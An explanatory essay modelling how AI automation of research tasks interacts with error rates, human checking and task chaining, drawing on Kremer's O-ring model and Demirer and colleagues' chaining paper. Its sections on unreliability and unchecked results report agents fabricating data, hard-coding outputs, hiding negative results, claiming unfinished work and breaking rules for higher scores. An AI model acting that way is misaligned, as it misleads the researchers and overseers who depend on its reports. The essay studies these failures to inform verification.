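That very forgiving standard assumes that quality rises in proportion to hours without limit. If quality means the chance of making no serious mistake, it can't exceed 1. A researcher who already gets each of five tasks right 99% of the time completes about 95% of projects without error. Handing one task to a machine and doing the other four perfectly would match that only if the machine were 95% reliable. The focus effect is therefore large when people make many mistakes for lack of time or when more thought keeps improving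 the work, and small when the work is already nearly free of errors.

The model also assumes that workers spend freed hours where they improve the product most. Gans's later paper, *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation*, considers workers who put extra time into the tasks they enjoy. Employers can set a minimum number of hours for a task but can't stop workers from exceeding it. An engineer might spend the hours that AI frees on polishing a plotting tool.

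### When automation comes in bundles

Automating one task can raise or lower the return to automating the next. The researcher now does the remaining tasks better, so a machine compares less well with the researcher on each. But output is also higher, so the same percentage improvement is worth more.

In the table, the first effect wins at θ = 0.5. One automated task adds 0.22 and a second takes away 0.06. The second effect wins at θ = 1, where the first task adds 1.44 and the second adds 2.19. With five tasks, the second gain exceeds the first when

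4.63θ² − 4.88θ + 1 > 0,

which for any machine worth using means a θ above 0.78.

Because each additional automated task adds more than the last, automating two tasks can be profitable when automating one is not. Suppose that each machine costs 1.6 times the value of the original output, and that θ = 1. One machine adds 1.44, which is less than its cost, but two add 3.63 and cost 3.2. Steady progress in AI can therefore produce sudden jumps in adoption. If θ rises gradually from a low level, the firm automates nothing until θ reaches 0.95, then automates two tasks at once, and a third at about 1.00. Automating only one task would not be profitable until θ reached 1.06.

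However, the machines in this example are expensive. With five tasks, firms jump from automating none to automating two only if renting a machine costs more than about 0.9 times the original output. With ten tasks, the threshold is about 0.5. Below the threshold, firms automate one task first and add others later. A coding agent probably costs much less than the value of what the researcher produces, so this mechanism alone gives little reason to expect AI companies to automate several tasks at once. The mechanism matters more if r includes the cost of reorganising work around each new tool.

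*Workflows and Automation*, a Stanford working paper, gives a different reason for sudden jumps, one that applies even if machines aren't expensive. Doing one task can make people better at related tasks. For example, a researcher who prepares the data by hand may notice oddities that matter in the analysis. Automating the first few tasks in such a cluster has little or no effect on output, because people still do some of them to stay good at the rest. Output rises more when machines take over the remaining tasks.

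### Pay under partial automation

Labour income can rise while machines take over tasks, because the hours that people still work affect a more valuable product. In the model, output after automation, Y, is proportional to h raised to the power n − k, so an extra hour is worth (n − k)·Y/h. In the five-task example with θ = 0.8, automating two tasks makes an extra hour 1.78 times as valuable as it was before automation. Automating four makes it 0.41 times as valuable, because output has fallen from its peak and the researcher's time affects just one task.

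How much of this reaches the researcher depends on how the firm sets pay. Suppose the researcher receives a fixed share of output after rent, and a machine costs half the original output. Automating two tasks at θ = 0.8 then raises output after rent from 1 to 1.96, so the researcher's income nearly doubles. With four tasks automated, almost no output is left to share after rent.

Gans notes in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that bargaining makes the effect on wages less predictable once full automation is credible, because the firm then has a better alternative to employing the worker. Imas adds in a blog post that firms have the strongest incentive to automate the last human task in a job, since this saves the whole wage. A worker's pay could therefore rise with each task that AI takes over, then stop entirely when AI takes over the last one.

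### How unreliable a fast task can be

Flaws in the early stages of AI-run research can invalidate everything that follows. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026), on AI agents in the earth sciences, describes agents that responded to a failed download by filling variables named as if they held model output with random numbers. In *PRBench* (2026), a set of tasks in which agents reproduce physics papers, some agents wrote plausible simulation code, ran into errors, and then produced correctly formatted data files from hard-coded values or fitted curves. In one task, the numbers in several key figures were wrong by orders of magnitude, and more skillful plotting or interpretation would not have helped.

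For the 100-hour project, we can calculate how often AI may ruin a project before its speed stops being worthwhile. Let e be the share of projects that an AI task spoils, and assume that a person would have spoiled none, that a spoiled project is worth nothing, and that nobody notices in time to fix it. With fixed proportions, a project takes 1 − a + a/s of its original time, so valid results per hour change by a factor of

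(1 − e) / (1 − a + a/s).

This equals 1 when e = a·(1 − 1/s), so the break-even error rate is the share of the project's time that AI saves. Coding ten times faster saves 36 of the 100 hours, so the engineer would do better without AI if it spoiled more than 36% of projects. The break-even rate is 18% for analysis and 9% for choosing the question.

The limit is strictest for short tasks that everything else relies on. Suppose data preparation takes 5 of the 40 coding hours. Doing it ten times faster saves 4.5 hours, so AI lowers output if it spoils more than 4.5% of datasets. If it spoils 10% of them, output falls by 6%.

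People make mistakes too, which loosens these limits. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, cites work that documented data leakage, where information from the test data gets into training, across seventeen scientific fields. AI coding breaks even if its success rate is at least 64% of the engineer's. If the engineer's own code would have spoiled 20% of projects, AI can spoil up to 49% and still break even.

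On the other hand, a wrong result that people believe can be worse than no result. If it does v times as much harm as a valid result does good, the break-even error rate falls to 36%/(1 + v). If the harm equals the benefit, the rate is 18%.

Recent evaluations find high rates of error when agents handle most of the workflow. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) examines agents' work on 100 research tasks and finds overclaiming with concealed negative results in 78% of analyses, and circular validation or reliance on shortcuts in 69%. In one run, the agent identified that its baseline was broken, did not make the one-line fix, and opened its abstract with the false claim. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark, MLR-Bench, in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of the cases inspected.

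If four in five of an agent's results are invalid, it can still produce more valid results per hour than a person by working more than five times as fast, which AI can easily do. But readers would not know which fifth of the results to believe, and finding out might take longer than doing the research themselves.

### Many small steps

The 36% limit is for coding as a whole, which consists of many smaller pieces of work. If the 40 hours of coding are 40 separate pieces, and an error in any of them spoils the project, AI can get only 1.1% of the pieces wrong before it stops being worthwhile.

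*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the usual illustration. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, all N steps succeed with probability pᴺ. At 99% per step, the chance of completing the whole task falls below one half at 69 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out that once step accuracy is high, a small gain in it can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish. At 99.9% per step, the chance of success stays above one half for up to 692 steps.

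Independence of errors is a strong assumption, though a pessimistic one when each task is reliable. If each of ten tasks succeeds 99% of the time and errors are independent, all ten succeed about 90% of the time. If the errors always occur in the same projects, all ten succeed 99% of the time. If no two errors occur in the same project, all ten succeed 90% of the time, which is the lowest possible figure and almost the same as under independence.

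The formula can still be too optimistic if accuracy falls as the work goes on. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models on tasks of different lengths. One, Qwen3 30B, succeeded on 76% of short tasks, which implies 33% on tasks about four times as long, but it managed only 22%. The paper attributes such gaps to agents persisting in an error after making it. Yet average success across all ten models fell from 76% to 51%, a much smaller drop than the formula implies, although averaging across models of unequal ability explains part of the difference. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, concludes that the assumption of independent errors is a useful null model but not a confirmed law. Long runs tend either to go well or to go badly wrong, and researchers can't yet reliably predict which will happen.

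### Catching errors and trying again

All of this assumes that nobody catches the error in time. Kremer also considers production in stages, where workers can detect a mistake and stop before more work goes into a defective item. In his example, one of Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas and another painted most of a figure. Rembrandt added the face and hands only if the figure was acceptable. In such a process the most skilled workers belong at the end, where a mistake wastes the most work.

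In research, people can often redo the flawed task. Suppose AI does the coding in 4 hours, and whenever someone finds a flaw in the code, the engineer repeats all the work from coding up to the point where the flaw was found. If each failed attempt wastes w hours, the break-even error rate is 36/(36 + w).

| When someone finds the flaw | Hours wasted per failed attempt | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|
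| Right after coding | 4 | 90% |
| After the runs | 19 | 65% |
| After the analysis | 39 | 48% |
| In the final review | 54 | 40% |

If errors are detected immediately, AI can fail nine times in ten and still save time, as long as each new attempt has the same chance of success as the last. Retrying doesn't help if the AI makes the same mistake every time.

Detection also takes time. Suppose that an engineer spends 8 hours reviewing each attempt and finds every flaw. An attempt now takes 12 hours instead of 4, which lowers the break-even error rate from 90% to 70%. Compared with not checking at all, the review is worthwhile only if AI would spoil more than 13% of projects. Below that, it costs more time than it saves, unless wrong results do harm beyond the wasted hours. (One review can also cover a run of several AI tasks, the case that Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) study in *Chaining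 Tasks, Redefining Work*.)

An AI agent is usually not the best judge of its own mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an analysis of 2,518 agent runs in which agents rarely caught their own errors and often failed to recover from the first one. *Autonomous Research Agents* describes an agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks when none passed verification. Building verification into the system brought the agent's claims in line with the verified results. Simple automatic checks can also work for known problems. The developers in *From FAIR to AWARE* now run a program that halts the agent's work when it finds random numbers in place of model output, and the program has already halted work for this reason.

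Other flaws are harder to find, especially for someone who sees only the finished paper. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) cites an evaluation of two AI research systems that found data leakage, misused metrics and cherry-picked benchmarks. Detecting these flaws required the logs and code from the whole workflow. Even these records may not be enough. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), researchers altered 25 claims to inflate the results and asked AI auditors to find them in the research records. The auditors missed some, and their success depended on how easily they could locate the relevant evidence in the records.

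### Work that survives a failed part

Some tasks can fail without spoiling the whole. Kremer mentions a second pilot who takes over if the first one fails. Improving one pilot makes it less valuable to improve the other, as with the overlapping bug checks in the first section. This is the reverse of the O-ring result. Similarly, if two AI agents write the same analysis code independently, a disagreement between their results reveals many errors that would have gone unnoticed with only one agent.

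Some research also depends on the best attempt, as when a team tests twenty ideas and needs only one to work. An unreliable AI that produces ideas quickly may be very useful there if someone can tell which idea worked. O-ring logic still applies to the experiment that tests each idea, since a bug in the evaluation code can make the wrong idea look best.

The model also fits small units of work better than large ones. In *The classic model that shows why AI exposure could increase wages*, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin find the model most convincing for individual workers and less so for whole economies, which have more room to substitute and reorganise. AI research probably falls somewhere in between. One corrupted dataset can ruin a project, but a field can still get the right answer if several teams are working on the same question with different data.

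## Handing AI several consecutive tasks at once

Checking AI's work after every task can use up much of the time that AI saves. The alternative is a chain, in which AI does several consecutive tasks and a person checks only the last output. In the October 2026 version of their paper, Demirer and colleagues work out when a chain saves time.

Their example is a data scientist whose workflow has five tasks: defining a business question, finding the data, building the analysis, drafting a report and presenting the findings. The data scientist does the first and last tasks in person. AI does the three in between, and the data scientist reads only the draft report. Finding the data and building the analysis are therefore automated, while drafting the report is augmented. In the model, a person has to check any AI task that stands alone, so automation happens only inside a chain. (The paper calls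 the individual units "steps" and uses "task" for whatever a worker handles as one piece.)

### What a chain costs

Each task has a manual time tᴹ, which a person needs to do it without AI, and a checking time tᴬ, which a person needs to instruct the AI and check one attempt. The AI succeeds with probability

q = α^d,

where α, between 0 and 1, is the quality of the AI and d is how difficult the task is for it. At α = 0.9, the AI succeeds 90% of the time on a task of difficulty 1 and about 31% of the time on a task of difficulty 11.

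The person keeps asking the AI until an attempt succeeds. Let N be the expected number of attempts. There is always a first attempt, and with probability 1 − q it fails and the person has to start again, so N = 1 + (1 − q)·N, which gives N = 1/q. A single AI task therefore takes tᴬ/q hours of human time on average, and handing it over saves time if that is less than tᴹ.

If failures are independent, a chain's chance of success is the product of its tasks' success rates. Each attempt takes only the checking time of the last task, r, so a chain from task ℓ to task r costs

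tᵣᴬ / (q_ℓ · … · qᵣ).

Adding a task to the front of a chain lowers the chance of success but doesn't lengthen the check. For example, suppose two neighbouring AI tasks have success rates q₁ and q₂ and the same checking time t. Checking them separately takes t/q₁ + t/q₂ on average, while checking them as a chain takes t/(q₁q₂). The chain takes less time whenever q₁ + q₂ is more than 1. Two tasks at which AI succeeds 60% of the time are therefore better chained, even though the chain succeeds only 36% of the time.

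In the 100-hour project, coding, running the experiments and analysing the results take 75 hours by hand. Suppose AI succeeds at each task 90% of the time, and a check takes 8 hours for the code, 2 for the runs and 5 for the analysis. With a check after each task, the three take 16.7 hours on average. If AI does all three in a chain and only the final analysis is checked, they take 5/0.729, or 6.9 hours.

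The firm in the model chooses the arrangement that needs the fewest human hours. The number of possible arrangements grows exponentially with the number of tasks, but the firm doesn't need to compare them all. In the best arrangement of the first k tasks, either a person does task k or a chain ends there, and the firm has already worked out the best arrangement of the tasks before that task or chain.

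### When AI gets a task that a person does better

Because a chain needs only one check, the cheapest arrangement may give AI a task that a person would do faster alone. The paper's example has three consecutive tasks. Taking its units of time as hours:

| Task | By hand | One check | AI success rate | By AI with its own check | Cheaper alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 | Person (25) |
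| Middle | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 | Person (6) |
| Last | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 | AI (4.4) |

If each task is done by hand or by AI, whichever takes fewer hours for that task alone, the total is 25 + 6 + 4.4, or 35.4 hours. Handing all three to the AI as a chain takes 4/(0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 hours. The chain works only about one time in four, so the person checks the final output 3.9 times on average, but each check takes just 4 hours.

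The saving comes from adding the first task to the chain. If AI does only the last task, the chain takes 4.4 hours. Adding the middle task brings the total to 14.8 hours, an increase of 10.4 hours, which is more than the 6 hours of manual work it avoids. Adding the first task as well brings the total to 15.6 hours, an increase of only 0.8 hours, and avoids 25 hours of manual work. A chain can't skip a task, so AI has to do the middle task for the first and last to be in the same chain.

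The example relies on the first task being very slow to check. If AI does the first two tasks as a chain and the last one separately, the work takes 16.7 hours, only slightly more than the full chain. But if someone could check the first task alone in less than about 4.9 hours, the best plan would be to check it before moving on and have a person do the middle task.

Demirer and colleagues prove that no matter how much better a person is than AI at the middle task, there are neighbouring tasks that would make it cheaper to give the middle task to AI. They also prove that making AI more reliable at any of the three tasks never shifts the middle one back to the person. Both results assume that the rest of the workflow stays fixed. In *How AI is reshaping workflows and redefining jobs*, Burnham quotes Peyman Shahidi, a co-author of the paper, as saying that a single task that is very hard for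 AI can undermine the whole operation. In the example, "very hard" means a success rate below about 12%, because above that rate it is still worth giving the middle task to AI.

### Why the gains arrive unevenly

The best arrangement changes as AI improves. Demirer and colleagues illustrate this with a hard task (difficulty 11, 6 hours by hand, 3.5 to check) followed by an easy one (difficulty 1, 8 hours by hand, 4 to check). Three arrangements are cheapest at some level of AI quality:

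- A person does both tasks, which costs 14 hours.
- A person does the hard task and AI does the easy one, which costs 6 + 4/α.
- AI does both as a chain, which costs 4/α¹².

AI takes over the easy task once α passes 0.5, where 4/α falls below 8. The chain starts to cost the least at α ≈ 0.92. Having AI do the hard task with a separate check is never the best option, because by the time AI is good enough for that, the chain costs less.

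Within one arrangement, each further improvement in α saves less time, because there are fewer failed attempts left to avoid. At a threshold, the two best arrangements take the same total time, so the total doesn't suddenly drop, but the time saved by further improvement jumps. Raising α by 0.01 saves about 0.05 hours just below α = 0.92 and about 1.3 hours just above it. The chain's total difficulty is 12, so a 1% rise in α raises its chance of success by about 12%.

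The scale of α is arbitrary, so the unevenness might come from the scale. A more familiar measure is the horizon, the difficulty at which AI succeeds half the time. The table shows how much each doubling of the horizon saves.

| Horizon | α | Cheapest arrangement | Hours | Saved by this doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | Both by hand | 14.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.71 | AI does the easy task | 11.7 | 2.3 |
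| 4 | 0.84 | AI does the easy task | 10.8 | 0.9 |
| 8 | 0.92 | AI does the easy task | 10.4 | 0.4 |
| 16 | 0.96 | Chain | 6.7 | 3.6 |
| 32 | 0.98 | Chain | 5.2 | 1.5 |
| 64 | 0.99 | Chain | 4.6 | 0.6 |

The pattern is the same. The time saved per doubling falls from 2.3 hours to 0.4, then rises to 3.6 with the next doubling. Someone extrapolating from the earlier decline would probably have expected that doubling to save less than 0.4 hours.

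Demirer and colleagues compare this with the productivity J-curve, the tendency of technologies such as electricity and the computer to bring little benefit until firms reorganise around them. The resemblance is only partial, because measured productivity dips at first in the usual J-curve, while in this model the firm can always leave AI out, so its costs never rise. In a company with hundreds of different workflows, the workflows would cross their thresholds at different times, so total output would probably rise more smoothly than the table suggests.

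### Redrawing jobs

In the long-run version of the model, a firm can also change which tasks belong to which job. A job's wage is proportional to the total skill its tasks require, and the worker earns that wage even while doing the simplest of them. In the paper's example, a professor earns a professor's wage while wiping the board. The cost of a job is therefore proportional to its total skill times its total time.

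Handing work to someone else takes time, because the next person has to learn what was done and why. The firm pays for that time at the wage of the person handing over. If hand-offs were free, the firm would make every task a separate job.

The paper gives an example with three tasks:

| Task | Skill | Time | Hand-off time if a job ends here |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Second | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
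| Third | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Three separate jobs cost 3 × 4 + 1 × 2.5 + 2 × 2 = 18.5, and one job for everything costs 6 × 5 = 30. The best design has two jobs, with the first two merged to avoid the long hand-off, and costs 4 × 3.5 + 2 × 2 = 18.

AI could make these jobs narrower or broader. Suppose AI takes over the first task, and checking it needs a skill of 1 instead of 3 but just as much time. Splitting the three tasks into three jobs then costs 10.5, compared with 11 for two jobs, because the long hand-off takes up cheaper time. If AI instead takes over the third task, leaving a check that needs a skill of 0.25 and a time of 0.25, a single job for all three tasks is cheapest, at 13.8 compared with 14.1 for two jobs. Narrower jobs would also become more attractive if AI shortened the hand-offs, for instance by writing the accompanying notes. Demirer and colleagues therefore make no prediction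 about how broad jobs will become.

They also assume that the skills needed for different tasks don't overlap, which is doubtful in AI research. Someone who can analyse an experiment can usually read its code as well, and this overlap makes broad jobs cheaper than the model implies.

### When failures are not independent

The cost formula assumes that tasks fail independently and that each new attempt has the same chance of success as the last. The first assumption matters less than it might seem, because if q is the chance of doing a task correctly when all earlier tasks were done correctly, the product of the probabilities is exact whether or not errors tend to occur together.

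Some models make errors in clusters. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* found that models became more likely to err after seeing their own earlier errors, unless they reasoned before answering. These extra errors don't lower the success rate of a chain, since the attempt has already failed at the first error. But in the same experiments, accuracy also fell because the model had more text to keep track of. A success rate measured on a task by itself may therefore overstate how often the model succeeds at the same task late in a chain.

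The form q = α^d means that the risk of failure is constant per unit of difficulty. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the same form, measuring difficulty by how long a task takes a person. This form implies that the length of task an agent completes 80% of the time is about a third of the length it completes half the time.

Later analyses, including one by Ord, concluded that the risk declines as a task goes on, which would make long chains more reliable than the formula implies. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the usual data, which record how often agents succeed on tasks of different lengths, can't support this conclusion. If tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, average success falls more slowly at long lengths even when the risk within each task is constant, because the remaining successes come mostly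 from tasks that are easy for their length.

Zhao instead compares repeated runs of the same task in METR's data. For the leading models in the newer of two data releases, the median estimate implies that the cumulative risk of failure grows roughly with the square of task length. Two equally long consecutive tasks, each with a 90% success rate, would then both succeed about 66% of the time, rather than the 81% given by the chain formula. This is weak evidence against the formula. The inference assumes that a long task behaves like a short one continued, which can't be tested with these data. When Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on, the data no longer ruled out a constant risk per unit of time for any of the ten leading models.

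The assumption about retries is harder to defend. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, the agent either always succeeded or always failed. If runs were independent, the figure would be about 60%. Much of the difference may come from some tasks being harder for AI than their length suggests, but the manager of a new project doesn't know in advance which tasks those are.

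When success rates differ between projects, using the average rate understates the number of attempts needed. Suppose AI succeeds 90% of the time on half of all projects and 10% of the time on the other half. The average success rate is 50%, which suggests two attempts per project. The true average is 5.6 attempts, because the hard projects need ten each on average.

In the extreme case, a chain that fails once will always fail. The person in the three-task example would then spend 4 hours trying the chain once, and do all 39 hours of work by hand if it failed. This takes 33.0 hours on average, compared with 35.8 hours for assigning each task separately if retries are equally useless there. The chain still takes less time, but it saves 8% instead of 56%.

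### Wrong results that pass the check

The model also assumes that the person can tell from the last output whether the whole chain succeeded. Suppose instead that the check catches only a share c of flawed outputs and never rejects a good one. If Q is the chain's chance of success, the person accepts an attempt with probability Q + (1 − Q)(1 − c). For the three-task chain, where Q is 0.26, this gives:

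| Flawed outputs caught | Hours until the person accepts a result | Accepted results that are right | Right results per 100 hours | Wrong results per 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15.6 | 100% | 6.4 | 0 |
| 90% | 12.1 | 78% | 6.4 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 6.4 | 41% | 6.4 | 9.3 |
| 0% | 4.0 | 26% | 6.4 | 18.6 |

A check that misses more errors makes the chain look more efficient, because more wrong results get through while the number of right results per hour stays the same. If people make no mistakes and a wrong result does as much harm as a right one does good, the check must catch at least 80% of flawed outputs for the chain to beat assigning each task separately.

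Some flaws in research show only in the logs and code, which casts doubt on the model's assumption that reading the final paper is a good enough check. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) had an AI auditor judge whether studies by two automated research systems were flawed. The auditor was right 51% of the time when given only the final paper, which is about chance level, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code. These figures measure accuracy, not the share of flaws caught, and a human expert might do better.

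The flaws are also common. Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had nine agents each write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers. Of the 135 results, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the agent claimed work it had never done or reported numbers that contradicted its own records.

Many of these errors would be hard to notice even for someone who looked at the records. *Beyond fabrication* examined 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, metric or run. A check that only searched the files for each number would have accepted 87% to 95% of these misattributed numbers. The survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) notes that code can also run without errors while implementing the wrong algorithm.

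*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) helps explain which tasks are safe to leave inside a chain. It distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts can agree on whether an answer is right, from fuzzy ones, such as deciding what a paper's results imply. On some fuzzy tasks, human judgement is systematically wrong. Training AI on human approval makes the problem worse, because the errors that survive training tend to be the ones that reviewers miss. A second AI with similar training may miss them too.

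Errors can also mislead the AI itself before anyone checks. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) looked at records of agents trying to speed up the training of a small language model. Of the results that the agents read as improvements, only 16% beat their best so far, but later experiments built on 91%. Of the supposed improvements in hardware design, 29% were real and agents built on 52%. The misreading probably mattered less there, since the agents built just as often on results they read as failures.

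A person can reduce the problem by ending a chain where errors are easy to see. In the 100-hour project, the chain from coding to analysis saved nearly 10 hours, partly by dropping the 8-hour code review. But a bug in the evaluation code may produce plots that look normal. It might be better to end the first chain after coding and check the code by rerunning an old experiment whose result the engineer already knows.

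### Longer checks and costly retries

If the last output doesn't reveal earlier errors, the person has to check the earlier work too, which takes longer as the chain grows. Demirer and colleagues leave this out for simplicity, but note that chains can still save time if each added task lengthens the check by less than the task would take on its own.

The saving depends heavily, however, on how long the check takes, because the person repeats it on every attempt. In the three-task example, an extra hour of checking per attempt adds 3.9 hours in total. If each automated task adds more than about 16 minutes to the check, it is best to chain only the first two tasks. If each adds more than 5.3 hours, no chain is worthwhile. If the person had to check all three outputs in full every time, each attempt would take 32.5 hours and the whole chain 127 hours, more than three times as long as doing everything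 by hand.

Each retry is also another chance for a flawed output to be accepted. The risk is greater if someone keeps the best of several attempts instead of the first acceptable one. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) found that the highest-scoring coding agent runs were disproportionately ones that broke the rules. Both research systems that Luo and colleagues tested chose which experiments to report partly by their scores on the test data, which inflates the reported results.

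Finally, the model treats the AI's own work as free because firms often pay a flat subscription. That is reasonable for drafting a report but not for training an AI model. Suppose one of the first two tasks in the example includes an experiment. A person who does the tasks by hand runs it once, while the chain runs it 3.9 times on average. The chain is cheaper only if each run costs less than about 7 hours of the person's time. A large training run costs far more than that, so it makes sense to check the code before launching one.

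## Why the order and clustering of automated tasks matter

Only neighbouring tasks can share a check, so two workflows in which AI is good at the same share of tasks can gain quite different amounts. What matters here is the sequence of the work itself. (The order in which AI takes tasks over, which earlier affected only how much credit each one got, is a separate matter.)

### The same four tasks in a different order

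Demirer and colleagues give an example with two tasks that are easy for AI and two that are hard. Each easy task takes 8 hours by hand and 6 hours to check, and AI succeeds at it 70% of the time. Each hard task takes 6 hours by hand and 3.5 hours to check, and AI succeeds at it 30% of the time.

None of the four tasks is worth giving to AI on its own. An easy task would take 8.6 hours on average with AI, compared with 8 by hand, and a hard one would take 11.7 hours, compared with 6. If easy and hard tasks alternate, chains don't help either. For example, an easy task chained to the hard one after it takes 16.7 hours (3.5/(0.7 × 0.3)), while a person could do both in 14. So a person does all four tasks, which takes 28 hours.

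If the two easy tasks are next to each other, AI can do both as a chain in 6/0.7², or 12.2 hours, instead of 16. The total falls from 28 hours to 24.2, and AI does half of the tasks instead of none. Three of the six possible orders put the easy tasks side by side, and the other three still take 28 hours.

Clustering still matters as AI improves. Suppose AI gets better only at the easy tasks. Chaining two of them saves time once AI's success rate exceeds 61%, while handing over a single one saves time only above 75%. Between 61% and 75%, the workflow therefore uses AI only if the easy tasks are adjacent. Above 75%, AI does the easy tasks in either arrangement, but they need two checks when scattered and one when adjacent. Needing only one check saves 5.6 hours at a success rate of 80% and 5.9 hours at 90%.

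The example works because a person does the hard tasks in every order. In the previous section's three-task example, AI did the hard middle task so that the chain could reach the slow task before it. A hard task reliably breaks up a chain only if doing it by hand is quick compared with the extra attempts needed if AI did it. If every check takes one hour, a person does a task with AI success rate q in every order as long as it takes at most 1/q − 2 hours by hand. This limit is 8 hours for a task AI gets right one time in ten, but only 1.3 hours at a success rate of 30%. AI may do tasks above this limit as part of a chain, and then the order probably matters less.

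In the 100-hour project, coding, running the experiments and analysing the results are neighbours. As before, let AI succeed at each 90% of the time, with checks of 8, 2 and 5 hours. Now suppose that a person has to do one of the last two by hand. If it is the runs, which take 15 hours, coding and analysis each need their own check and the three tasks take 29.4 hours. If it is the analysis, which takes 20 hours, AI can do the coding and the runs as a chain, and the total is 22.5 hours. The person does more manual work in the second case, yet the total is 7 hours lower. (This assumes that a 2-hour look at the runs reveals any bugs in the code, which is doubtful.)

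### The fragmentation index

Demirer and colleagues propose a fragmentation index for comparing workflows without finding the best arrangement of each. The index is the average time a workflow would take if a manager could foresee which tasks AI would get right at the first attempt. The manager would give each unbroken run of those tasks to AI as one chain with one check, unless a person could do the whole run faster. The manager would have every other task done separately, by hand or by repeated AI attempts, whichever is quicker. The index is low when the tasks that AI does reliably are next to each other, because they then form fewer, longer runs.

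The index has a simple form if every check takes one hour and every task takes at least an hour by hand:

index = Σ (1 − qᵢ)·min(tᵢᴹ, 1/qᵢ) + Σ qᵢ − Σ qᵢ₋₁·qᵢ.

The first sum is the expected time spent on tasks that AI would get wrong at first. The other two together give the expected number of chains, each of which adds one hour. A chain begins at task i if AI gets that task right and the one before it wrong, which has probability qᵢ·(1 − qᵢ₋₁). Only the last sum, which multiplies the success rates of neighbouring tasks, depends on the order.

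The table shows the formula's results for a version of the four-task example in which every check takes 1 hour and every task takes 1.3 hours by hand. The success rates are still 70% and 30%.

| Order | Sum over neighbouring pairs | Index | Lowest achievable hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, hard, hard, easy | 0.51 | 4.09 | 5.20 |
| Easy, hard, easy, hard | 0.63 | 3.97 | 5.20 |
| Easy, easy, hard, hard | 0.79 | 3.81 | 4.64 |
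| Hard, easy, easy, hard | 0.91 | 3.69 | 4.64 |

The index correctly separates the orders in which a chain is worthwhile from those in which it isn't, but it understates how much the order affects the hours. From the second row to the third, the index falls by 4% while the hours fall by 11%. The last order also scores better than the third, although both take the same number of hours, because the index gives some weight to the chance that a hard task succeeds next to an easy one.

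In general, Demirer and colleagues prove that the index lies between one eighth and five quarters of the lowest achievable time. The lower limit rises to one quarter if every task takes at least as long by hand as a check does. These limits are loose. Even with the lower limit at one quarter, one workflow is certain to take longer than another only if its index is more than five times as high. The index is therefore more useful for seeing why order matters than for predicting hours. The proof also suggests a practical rule, which is to keep adding tasks to a chain while the chain's chance of success stays fairly high, then check and start a new one.

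### Do people use AI on neighbouring tasks?

If chaining matters in practice, AI use should come in blocks. Demirer and colleagues look for this pattern in 17,925 tasks across 872 occupations from O\*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks in each occupation.

To measure what AI could do, they use ratings from Eloundou and colleagues (2024), in which people judged whether a language model, alone or with extra software, would at least halve the time a task takes without lowering quality. To measure what AI actually does, they use Anthropic data that match millions of Claude conversations to O\*NET tasks. By these measures, 44% of tasks are suitable for AI and AI does 13%. The 13% figure is probably too low because it leaves out other companies' AI and counts a task as manual if Anthropic withheld or could not classify all the conversations about it.

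O\*NET doesn't record the order of tasks, so Demirer and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5-mini, order each occupation's list. To get sequences that no model had produced, they also used descriptions of business processes, such as procurement and order management, from the American Productivity & Quality Center, whose members write down the steps in the order they perform them. This second sample has 13,482 steps in 525 groups. It contains no information about AI, so they gave each step the labels of the O\*NET task with the most similar wording. Only 15% of steps had a close enough match, and they treated the rest as unsuitable for AI and done by people. As a result, 12% of steps are labeled suitable for AI and 4% are labeled done by AI.

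AI use comes in blocks in both samples. In the occupations, runs of consecutive tasks done by AI average 1.45 tasks, well above the average in 1,000 random reshuffles of the same tasks. In the business processes, they average 1.16 tasks, compared with 1.09 after reshuffling. But most runs are short. These averages imply that at least 55% of runs in the occupations and at least 84% in the business processes consist of a single task.

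Automated tasks could cluster in blocks simply because some kinds of work suit AI better than others. Demirer and colleagues therefore compare similar tasks in different occupations. For example, AI prepares reports on environmental issues for atmospheric scientists but not for biologists. Among 10,708 such tasks, AI was 11 percentage points more likely to do a task if it also did the one before, and 11 points more likely if it did the one after. These estimates control for whether the task is suitable for AI and how many tasks the occupation has.

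About half of the effect disappears in stricter comparisons. Within broad families of occupations, the figures fall to 6 and 5 points. Within groups of similar tasks, they fall to 5 and 4 points, based on the 4,096 tasks in groups where AI does some tasks but not others. In this last comparison, whether AI does a task two places away makes almost no difference, as expected when most runs are so short. Five points is still sizeable, given that AI does only 13% of tasks overall.

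The effect is weaker for tasks that people mostly hand over to Claude instead of working through them together. Anthropic labels these tasks as automated based on the style of the conversation, not on whether anyone checked the result. With the same stricter comparisons, an AI-executed neighbour raises the chance that a task has this label by only 1 or 2 percentage points, and the estimates are often not statistically significant. Only 4% of tasks have the label, so a real effect would be hard to detect. The weak result still matters because handing a task over is closer to a chain in the model than working through it together is.

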